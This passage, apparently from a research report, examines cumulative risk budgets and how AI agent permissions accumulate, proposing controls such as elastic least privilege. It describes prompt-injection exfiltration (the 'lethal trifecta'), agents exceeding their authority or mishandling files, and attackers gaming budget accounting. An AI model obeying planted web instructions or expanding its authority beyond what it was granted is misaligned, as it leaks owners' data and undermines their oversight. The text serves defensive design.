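Anchoring to a baseline preserves its faults as well as its strengths. In the last section's fine-tuning experiments, matching the original Mistral model meant still answering almost half of harmful requests. A KL penalty can also hinder repairs, because it penalizes any change, good or bad. With the same β and 1-point reward advantage as before, a good answer that the reference gives once in 1,000 attempts would rise to only about 7 in 1,000. If the reference never gives that answer, no reward will make the trained model give it.

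A minimum score doesn't have this problem, since it blocks only losses. Reviewers who distrust the original system can instead use a fixed standard, such as a score of 85, and require the system to reach it before they approve anything else. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out the mathematics of training with several references at once. Using several references reduces the effect of one bad one, but it wouldn't help with a fault that all of them share.

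A baseline can also become too low when the system improves. Suppose the chatbot had started at 60 and good updates had raised it to 90. With a margin of 3, the anchored floor would still be 57. An update that dropped the score from 90 to 57 would pass, although the chatbot would go from complying with 10 of every 100 harmful requests to complying with 43. Adding step review would stop this sudden drop, but eleven approved updates that each lost 3 points could still take the score from 90 to 57.

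The obvious fix is to raise the baseline whenever the score reaches a new high. With a 3-point margin, a chatbot that reaches 90 would then have a floor of 87. Random variation makes this rule stricter than it looks. If each test has a typical random error of 1 point, the best of twenty results from an unchanged chatbot will be about 1.9 points too high on average, which uses up more than half of the margin. Reviewers can avoid this by retesting the improved version before raising the baseline, and basing the new baseline only on the retest.

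Neither repair helps if the harm is something nobody measured at the start. According to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, surgeons adopted large metal-on-metal hips partly because they expected less wear and fewer dislocations, and patients worldwide received more than a million. A comparison on those two measures could have favoured the new hips. The harm came from tiny metal particles that entered patients' blood as the surfaces rubbed together. *Framing the failure of medical implants* reports that blood tests later showed hips could be failing in patients who felt no pain.

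The registries exposed the problem because they counted repeat operations for any reason, which didn't require knowing about the particles. An AI company could likewise track a broad outcome, such as all serious complaints, alongside its specific tests, but it may still learn of a problem late. The FDA did not order manufacturers to study metal-on-metal hips already in use until May 2011, nearly three years after it had cleared the ASR XL, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

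## Cumulative budgets that every step draws on

Baseline anchoring works when reviewers can measure the whole system, as they can by giving the chatbot its safety test. This is harder for some harms, such as the chance of a rare accident or how much a series of published statistics reveals about one person. For these, reviewers can estimate what each step adds, keep a running total, and limit that total with a cumulative budget.

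To set one up, an organisation chooses a unit of harm or risk and a total, B. It estimates a charge c for each proposed step and approves step n only if

c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n ≤ B.

If a step would take the sum above B, the reviewers reject it or refer it to someone with more authority. This limits the actual harm only on one condition. If H is the harm from all the approved steps together, then

H ≤ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n.

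The chatbot's score meets this condition because its losses add up. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong also meets it, because that chance is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to limit the chance that a self-modifying AI system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement. The two chatbot filters don't meet the condition, because removing both raised the attack success rate by far more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

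Reviewers also have to decide whether improvements restore the budget. If a 3-point gain in the chatbot's score adds 3 points back, a 10-point budget accepts and rejects the same updates as a baseline comparison with a 10-point margin. If gains add nothing back, a chatbot that repeatedly lost 3 points and regained them would exceed the budget on its fourth loss, even though its score never fell below 87. That would be needlessly strict for a test score, but it makes sense for irreversible harm, such as the release of private information.

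### Differential privacy

Mathematicians have proved that the condition holds in *differential privacy*, a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. Suppose a hospital answers questions such as "How many patients have diabetes?" and adds random noise to every answer. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can make an answer at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely.

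Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the full definition. For any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers, the method M must satisfy

P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) in S) + δ.

Here δ (delta) is roughly the chance that the privacy loss is much worse than ε.

For a simple count with ε = 0.1, the hospital's noise would typically be about 14 patients in either direction, which protects privacy well in any single answer. But someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the noise to about 1.4 patients, almost low enough to detect a single patient.

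Under *basic composition*, the values of ε add up, so 100 questions at 0.1 cost 10. *Advanced composition* gives a lower total in exchange for a small added failure probability δ′. For k questions with the same ε,

total ε = k · ε(e^ε − 1) + ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)).

With 100 questions, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, this comes to 1.05 + 4.80 = 5.85. The first term covers the average loss, which grows with the number of questions. The second allows for losses above the average. It grows only with the square root of the number of questions, because higher losses on some answers are partly offset by lower losses on others.

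| Questions at ε = 0.1 | Total under basic composition | Total under advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Both totals are valid, so the hospital can use the lower one, which is the basic total for up to 28 questions. Even 5.85 is a weak guarantee, because it allows one record to make an answer about 350 times as likely, but the basic total of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000.

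These results still hold when the questions are *adaptive*, with each one chosen after the analyst sees the earlier answers. But the analyst must fix the number of questions and the ε for each in advance, which few people exploring data can do. Rogers and colleagues therefore defined a *privacy filter*, which stops the analyst before the total privacy loss exceeds a set budget, and a *privacy odometer*, which gives an upper limit on the loss so far.

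They proved that adding up the values of ε works for both, even if the analyst chooses them along the way. Putting those values into the advanced formula does not necessarily work, because an analyst who can decide when to stop has many chances to stop at an unlucky moment. Their filter solved this, but with constants too large for practical use. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) introduced filters that essentially match the advanced formula.

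An AI developer that doesn't know how many updates it will make is in a similar position to this analyst. The hospital's main advantage is that it adds the noise itself, so it knows the most that each answer can take from the budget. The developer has no comparable formula for the most harm that another round of fine-tuning could do.

### Pollution increments

American law sets a budget for added air pollution in places where the air is still clean. One purpose listed in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of purpose* for this part of the Clean Air Act is to make economic growth consistent with "the preservation of existing clean air resources". The law limits how far pollution in each area may rise above a baseline concentration. These limits, called *increments*, depend on the area's class. Class I includes large national parks and wilderness areas. Other areas with clean air start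 in class II, and class III allows the largest increases.

| Pollutant and averaging period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, annual | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
| Particulate matter, annual | 5 | 19 | 37 |
| Particulate matter, 24 hours | 10 | 37 | 75 |

The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre. The U.S. Code also lets the Environmental Protection Agency replace the particulate limits with limits for PM-10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

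Suppose three factories that want to open in a class II area would raise the annual sulphur dioxide concentration by 8, 7 and 6 micrograms per cubic metre. The first two use 15 of the 20 available, so the third can't open as planned, although it pollutes less than either of the others. Budgets generally favour whoever applies first, which is a drawback because the third factory might be the most useful of the three.

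A separate ceiling prevents an area from using its whole increment if that would take the air above the national standard. The rules allow an area to exceed each of its 3-hour and 24-hour increments once a year. A state governor can also leave some pollution out of the count, including construction dust and pollution from new sources outside the United States, so the official total can understate the real increase.

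The baseline date also matters, because pollution already present then does not count against the increment. Stensvaag (2005), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, examines the "random, chaotic" process that sets these dates.

### Added risk at nuclear plants

When the owner of a nuclear plant asks to change its design or operation, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018) offers a way to show that the added risk is acceptable. It uses estimates of the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

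| Size of the increase | Yearly chance of core damage | Yearly chance of a large early release | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | The Commission considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Small | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | The Commission considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage, or 1 in 100,000 for a release |
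| Larger | More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | The Commission would not normally consider it |

For changes in the middle row, the limit on total risk acts as a budget. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage risk of 20 in a million per year and each change adds 9 in a million. Eight changes would bring the risk to 92 in a million, and a ninth would take it past the limit of 100.

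The top row leaves a gap, because a plant that started at 50 in a million could exceed the limit after 56 changes of 0.9 in a million each without being required to calculate the total for any of them. The Commission narrows the gap by telling owners to look for ways to reduce risk if there are signs that the total is considerably above the limit. It also asks them to track the combined effect of their changes, but sets no separate numerical limit on the sum of the increases.

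Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes every past change. If not, the owner should report the added risk from each approved change missing from the model, along with the equipment and procedures it affected. Recalculating the whole plant's risk with a complete model is safer than adding up old estimates, because the model can capture interactions between changes. The Commission acknowledges that some interactions are hard to model.

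The guide is voluntary, and the Commission treats the boundaries as approximate. The Commission also wants evidence that owners use risk analysis to reduce risk where that is worthwhile, not just to justify increases. Any organisation with a cumulative budget could benefit from similar evidence, since staff may start to see the unused part as theirs to use.

### Choosing a unit for AI risk

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of micrograms or core damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on measures of risk for the most advanced models. It also finds that companies usually judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, and often omit the rule for accepting them all together or leave it implicit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), four of five companies scored 0% for stating the risk they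 would tolerate in fully numerical terms, and the fifth, xAI, scored 50%.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting a risk budget, expressed as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, per unit of time. Developers would divide this budget among capabilities, for example allowing more cyberattack risk to build a better coding model. Where severity is hard to measure, the paper suggests limiting the probability of a described event, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

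Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the total budget, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. But AI developers lack aviation's long records of flights and failures, so they would rely heavily on expert judgment, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking test results to real-world harm remains difficult. A budget built on such estimates could look far more precise than it is.

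*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a unit that is easier to calculate, called Effective Compute-at-Risk. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores from 0 to 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many users and other systems it could affect. But the scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models so far, so when a more autonomous model appears, existing models get lower scores though they are no safer. The paper treats this adjustment as an advantage, but in a long-term budget, the same level of autonomy would use up less of the budget every year. Fixing the scale to a named model and date would solve that, though the scale might then fit later models badly.

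A company could also avoid a common unit by keeping separate budgets for different harms. It would then not have to decide how many privacy violations equal one cyberattack. Both regulators above do this. Air pollution law has a limit for each pollutant and averaging period, and the nuclear guide has one for each type of accident. However, separate budgets do not determine how much total risk is acceptable, and one exhausted budget can block a change that would greatly reduce another risk.

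### When losses are larger together

A budget can fail even with a good unit if the steps interact. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose dividing an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. They say the three parts only approximately add up to the total risk, and they use calibration to assign any interactions to the parts. That would work for the chatbot's two filters only if someone had first measured what happens with both removed.

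The way an organisation calculates its charges can also break the condition. Financial firms often use *value at risk*, the loss they expect not to exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. Suppose two updates each have an independent 4% chance of causing a $1 million loss. Each has a 95% value at risk of zero, because it causes no loss 96% of the time. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.8%, so the 95% value at risk for both together is $1 million, even though their separate charges add up to zero.

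*Expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this problem. Each update has an expected shortfall of $800,000, and the two together have an expected shortfall of about $1.03 million, well below the $1.6 million charged for them separately. However, reviewers have to estimate how bad the rare cases would be, and they have the least data about those.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a budget based on value at risk in a simulation of fifty AI agents that buy supplies for a company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company limited potential losses across all agents to $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase. Potential losses averaged 2.4 times the company's limit, and with a thousand agents they reached 48 times the limit.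 A shared budget kept potential losses within the limit in all 300 runs.

The budget charged 52 cents for each dollar spent, since the company could usually recover about 75 cents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then made the alert reduce the average recovery to 25 cents, so the average loss of 75 cents per dollar was higher than the charge. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its ledger showed no problem. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system reacted almost immediately. With a delay one-tenth as long as the rush, 39% of runs still went over the limit.

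Higher charges from the start would leave more room for such surprises. But in the simulation, charging four times the correct amount reduced completed purchases to 5% of the value the agents proposed, while charging half the correct amount led to overspending in 32% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler prefer to err towards high charges because blocked work is easier to notice than hidden losses. For software updates, testing the complete system after each step is a third option, though it takes more work than estimating a charge.

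### Budgets that renew

A limit on safety losses lets slow drift through if it renews periodically, as many financial budgets do. Suppose the chatbot company allows its safety score to fall by up to 10 points in any twelve months. Monthly updates that each lower the score by 0.8 points add up to a loss of only 9.6 points a year, so they never break the rule. After five years, the score has fallen by 48 points, from 90 to 42.

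This is a *rolling window*, which always covers the most recent twelve months. A window of w months with a budget of B allows an average loss of B/w per month forever. A budget that resets every January is even weaker, because the company could use 10 points in December and another 10 in January.

A budget stated as an annual figure does not always renew each year. The nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per year applies to the plant's entire risk, so increases from earlier years still count. If owners could instead add 1 in 100,000 to that risk every year, it could climb indefinitely.

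Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated an attacker who spread harmful purchases over three budget periods. Resetting the budget each period let 72% of those purchases through. One remedy is to keep the short budget, which catches sudden losses, and add a second one that never renews, but the right size is hard to choose. A single long-term budget of one and a half times the company's limit either stopped all work or made no difference.

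A permanent budget will also run out eventually if every step uses some of it. The organisation then needs a way to approve more without quietly raising the total. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's scheme, a higher authority grants a limited number of exceptions, which are recorded separately. In the simulation, this restored 93% of the ordinary work that followed a rush and added $75,000 of potential losses, all recorded. For a series of software updates, a full review could serve the same purpose, provided the reviewers decide openly how much more loss to accept.

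### Steps that escape the count

A cumulative budget can't account for unreported steps. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents AI companies changing their safety frameworks without disclosing it. Failed attempts are also easy to leave out. Wu and colleagues count them against their error budget and warn that restarting the system must not reset the count, since every attempt gives a bad change another chance to pass by luck.

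People or AI agents may also report a step but understate how much of the budget it should use. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an attacker tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small transfers. The checks on individual transfers let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped the attacker at $459,000 however small the transfers were. But when the attacker labelled non-refundable transfers as refundable, each one used less of the budget, and about $1 million got through.

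Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose having a trusted system identify and price each action, charging the highest plausible price for any action it doesn't recognise. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) similarly proposes pricing an agent's actions before they happen and deducting the price from a limited reserve. Someone has to maintain and audit the price list, and harmless new actions will sometimes be priced too high to approve.

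Outsiders may have trouble checking any of these accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept risks before they release a model.

Organisations can look for missing charges by occasionally measuring the whole system. Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for the risk model to match the plant as it actually is, including changes that plant owners may make without the Commission's approval, even though the guide doesn't govern those changes. If the chatbot's ledger showed 6 points spent and a new test showed a loss of 15, the company would know that 9 points were missing from the ledger. It could then search for unrecorded updates, undercharged updates and interactions between updates before approving anything else.

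## Permissions that accumulate in AI agents

The list of approvals an owner has given an AI agent can also understate what the agent is able to do. Suppose a coding agent asks to use Python to run a short test, and its owner clicks "always allow". The owner had one test in mind, but the agent can now run any Python program, including ones that delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs.

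Parkinson and colleagues therefore look beyond the list of grants to an agent's *effective authority*. They treat a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one particular folder. Effective authority is every such pair the agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. To measure how far an agent has moved from its original permissions, an auditor should compare its effective authority then and now. Counting grants is inadequate because one rule that allows all Python programs can give an agent more authority than fifty rules that each allow a single named command.

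### How authority grows

Standing approvals are the easiest source of growth to measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that these rules silently widen what the agent may do.

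Which later actions an approval covers depends on how the software stores it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured this for four coding agents. They worked out which approvals each agent would have stored after a number of ordinary tasks. Then they took new actions that would need approval in a fresh copy of the agent, and counted how many the stored approvals let through without a prompt.

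| Agent | What a stored approval covers | Actions no longer needing a prompt after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Every use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Every command that runs the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI started at 12% and reached 44% after the second task. Someone had a good reason for each of these approvals. The difference between 11% and 100% came mostly from a design choice that few users will have looked up.

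Credentials can be too broad from the start. GitHub, where programmers store and share code in *repositories*, offers an older type of access token that covers every repository its owner can reach. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that an agent with such a token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues (reported problems and requests).

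Agents can also acquire new tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes personal assistants that can install third-party "skills" or rewrite their own code. OpenClaw is the best known. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with its own programs, and marketplaces offer more than a million. Because these assistants often already hold the passwords to their owners' accounts, a new skill can expand what they can do in practice without anyone granting a new permission.

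Finally, permissions outlast the need for them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to pass a new setting from one file to another and needs access to the second file for only one step. The paper proposes a monitor that grants access for that step and then withdraws it, but most systems have no such monitor. As a result, large numbers of unused permissions accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

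### Three ordinary permissions

Suppose an AI office assistant gets permission to read the staff's shared files in January, to browse the web in March and to send email outside the company in May. Many human employees can do all three, but the combination is risky for an AI agent because a language model can treat text on a web page as instructions from its owner. Text written by a stranger could then lead the agent to email private files to an outsider.

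Any two of the permissions are much safer than all three:

| Permissions held | Why strangers can't easily obtain the files |
|---|---|
| Files and web | The agent cannot send email |
| Files and email | The agent doesn't read strangers' web pages, though it may still send a file by mistake |
| Web and email | The agent cannot read the files |

In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Later that year Meta published a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three in one session. Any of the three can complete the combination if it is added last, so a reviewer has to see which permissions the agent already has.

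A ban on combinations of permissions can also block many legitimate tasks if it counts every permission that an agent might use. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, wrote three such bans for a fictional company with six departments. One, for example, prohibited agents from both reading a database and making web requests. When applied to all the permissions that each department's agents could ever need, the bans blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both of the forbidden permissions. Noyan suggests enforcing the bans when an agent tries to use the second permission during a task, but has not tested this.

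### What people approve

Users approve much of this growth by clicking a button. They approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a widely repeated figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the engineer John Hughes wrote in March 2026. By August the company was reporting 97%.

Even a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Two other findings from Anthropic are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they do turn down proposals they can read and judge, although many probably objected to the approach rather than to any danger. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of their permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous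 command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated reviewer, a second AI model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, which may have lowered the overall refusal rate. Low stakes don't explain as well why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

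Even attentive users often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

People also delegate more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for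 interrupting were to supply technical information or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), and neither is necessarily about safety. Interrupting the agent also can't undo an email it has already sent. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

People other than programmers also grant broad permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could pass to various tools. For each item, participants could share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Of the participants, 82.8% chose "always" at least once, and only 3% avoided sharing anything that the task did not require. They shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the items were necessary,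 and 38% of the time when they knew they weren't. They chose "always" for 22% of financial items, compared with 56% of entertainment items. No real data was at stake, so people might be stricter with their own.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model to predict these choices, so that an assistant could make them without asking. The model was right 85.1% of the time. However, it predicts what a person would choose, and people often share more than the task needs. An agent that learned its permissions this way would overshare too, without the occasional refusal when a person takes a second look.

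### Elastic least privilege

Security engineers have long recommended *least privilege*, giving a person or program only the permissions the job requires. This is difficult with a general-purpose agent, because its job changes from one hour to the next. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic* least privilege, in which an agent normally holds very few permissions and borrows more when it needs them, and everything it borrows counts against a limited budget.

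The agent's owner sets a *baseline*, the permissions it holds at rest and doesn't pay for, and an *envelope*, the most it can borrow unless the owner changes the policy. The organisation's security staff set a *ceiling*, a list of combinations that the agent may never have, whatever its budget. A separate program, the issuer, controls the credentials and handles each request:

1. The agent asks for a permission and says how long it wants it.
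2. The issuer refuses if the permission lies outside the envelope or would break the ceiling.
3. Otherwise, the issuer works out the new cost per minute. If the budget could cover that for a set time (ten minutes in the paper's example), it grants a temporary *lease*. If not, it asks the owner.
4. While the lease lasts, its cost drains the budget, which also refills at a steady rate.
5. The permission returns to the issuer when the lease expires or when the agent gives it up early. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer takes back everything the agent has borrowed.

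The cost per minute is

cost = s · (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term in the brackets for each borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who has access. These numbers put the operations in order of power and do not measure expected harm. They also limit the length of a lease to 60/w minutes, or 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering.

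The multiplier s rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, then s = 1/(1 − φ). For the combination of untrusted content, private data and an outside channel, this gives:

| Properties present | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | The issuer refuses |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed, so a new permission can raise the price of the old ones.

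The remaining factor, h, raises the price of repeated requests. In the example below, each earlier request adds at most 0.25 to h, and this amount halves every 30 minutes. Because the price depends on all the permissions the agent holds at the time, an agent that assembles a powerful set one at a time pays at least as much per minute as one that requests them all together. By contrast, an ordinary permission prompt looks the same on the twentieth request as on the first.

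### Fixing a build

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a programmer who maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read the issues in both public repositories. Anyone can write an issue, so every session starts with untrusted content and a multiplier of 1.5. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

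The programmer asks the agent to repair a public repository whose code no longer builds. The agent first borrows permission to read the code. Six minutes later it finds the fault and borrows permission to write. Writing to a public repository is an outside channel, so the multiplier rises to 3. Because of the earlier request, h is 1.22 for the new permission. After another six minutes the agent finishes and gives both permissions back.

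| Stage | Cost per minute | Cost for six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The repair uses 93 units. If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240. Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions promptly. An agent that borrowed both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would have used 144.

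The agent's *planner*, the part that chooses its next action, receives these prices in advance, along with the current charges for permissions the agent isn't using. Parkinson and colleagues hope the planner will then choose the cheaper route, but the limits hold even if it doesn't.

### What the budget guarantees

Let e be the total weight of everything the agent has borrowed at a given moment. Added up minute by minute over any period,

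total of e ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × length of the period + extra credit from the owner.

The limit holds because the right-hand side is all the credit the agent can have had in the period, the budget never falls below zero, and each minute deducts at least e, since s and h are never less than 1. With the example's settings and no extra credit, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. With the multiplier at 3 throughout, the agent can use at most a third of that, or 300, which is equivalent to 100 minutes of write access spread over two or more repositories.

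Because the budget refills, it limits average use but not lifetime use. Other renewable budgets share this weakness. An agent that repeatedly renewed a one-hour lease to read one private repository in the same session would use about 3.25 units a minute. That is less than the refill rate, so the agent could continue forever.

The guarantee also covers only how much authority the agent holds and for how long. It doesn't cover the harm the agent does, because even brief access can be enough to publish a secret. Parkinson and colleagues recommend a ban or a separate approval for any permission whose misuse can't be undone. The issuer can count only the permissions that pass through it, so if the agent finds a forgotten password in a file, it gains authority that the issuer has no record of.

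### Why past permissions still count

In the office example, the assistant might read a private file, give up its access to the files, and then ask for permission to send email. It would never hold all three permissions at once, but the file's contents would still be in its working memory, and it could send them.

For this reason, the properties of a permission stay attached to a session after the permission ends. Before granting a request, the issuer does a small trajectory audit by checking the request against every permission the agent has held since the session began, not just those it holds now. The agent can't avoid this check by opening a new session, because only the owner can open one, or by starting helper agents, because they inherit the same history.

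This makes some legitimate work harder. An agent that has read public comments and private code can't then publish a cleaned-up version of the code unless the owner makes an exception. The rule also assumes that the agent's memory disappears when the session ends, which isn't true of assistants that keep notes from one task to the next. Their sessions would effectively never end, and after a few weeks most would have accessed both private data and untrusted content and could never use an outside channel again.

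Nobody has built or tested elastic least privilege, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their example to make its behaviour easy to see. They don't know whether planners would respond to prices, or how often owners would face requests that the budget can't cover. The guarantee is more certain because it follows from the accounting, but it holds only if the issuer controls every credential and someone has correctly labelled each tool as private, untrusted or outward-facing.

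### Starting afresh with every task

An alternative is to give each task its own permissions and let none of them carry over. Noyan tested this on 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which permissions to grant. A fixed list for each department limited what the model could grant.

To measure the effect, Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. On 100 test tasks, the department lists alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. An average task kept about 4.9 points, of which only about 0.5 were for permissions it did not need.

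Every removal raises the score on this measure, including mistaken ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The model left 21% of tasks without at least one permission they needed, or 23% once the department lists had also been applied. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require keeping that share below 10% and precision at 0.90 or higher. No version met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

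The tasks were also simple in that each description contained everything needed to work out the permissions. In the build repair above, by contrast, the agent had to read the code before anyone could know what it would need to change. Noyan's system does not yet handle tasks that turn out to need more permissions along the way.

### Expanding only on approval

Many existing systems start an agent with narrow permissions and ask a person before adding any. Progent, a 2025 system that Parkinson and colleagues mention, can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them. The person who approves expansions therefore carries the whole burden of limiting them.

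The evidence on permission prompts suggests that users will refuse very little. Writing rules in advance helps only partly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that when a rule tells the agent to ask, the user must still decide on every such action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control.

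An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can misinterpret earlier approvals. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded its authority, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, sometimes because the user had approved a similar one earlier. An approval can therefore expand what an agent is allowed to do even when no one has saved it as a rule.

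### When the same request keeps coming back

Suppose the programmer's agent repairs builds every week and needs write access each time. Eventually someone will suggest making the access permanent. The three approaches handle this differently.

| Approach | What remains after a task | How permanent authority grows |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic least privilege | The baseline | The owner accepts a proposal based on past leases |
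| Fresh permissions for each task | Nothing | Someone widens the department list or loosens the model's settings |
| Expansion on approval | Whatever the user chose to keep | The user clicks "always allow" |

Under the elastic scheme, an audit counts how often the agent has borrowed each permission. If a permission appears in a large enough share of recent tasks, the audit proposes adding it to the baseline. It also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses. The owner decides, and the new baseline must respect the ceiling. If the owner made write access to the public repository permanent, every later session would begin with untrusted content and an outside channel. Because of the ceiling, the issuer would then refuse all requests to read private code, and the owner would soon notice the refusals.

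The ceiling would not stop slower growth. Borrowing read access to all 48 private repositories at once would use at least 144 units a minute. Even a full budget can't support that for ten minutes, so the request would go to the owner as a single, obviously large decision. But the same 48 permissions could join the baseline one at a time, each after a few weeks of regular use. The agent would then hold them all permanently without using any of the budget, which counts only authority above the *current* baseline. The guarantee would still be true, but it would cover less and less of what the agent could do.

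Parkinson and colleagues recognise that reasonable additions can build up in this way and leave the problem for future research. One remedy is to keep the first baseline and show it next to every proposal. In the example, the total weight would have risen from 2 at the baseline to 50. The owner could also set a non-renewing limit on that total.

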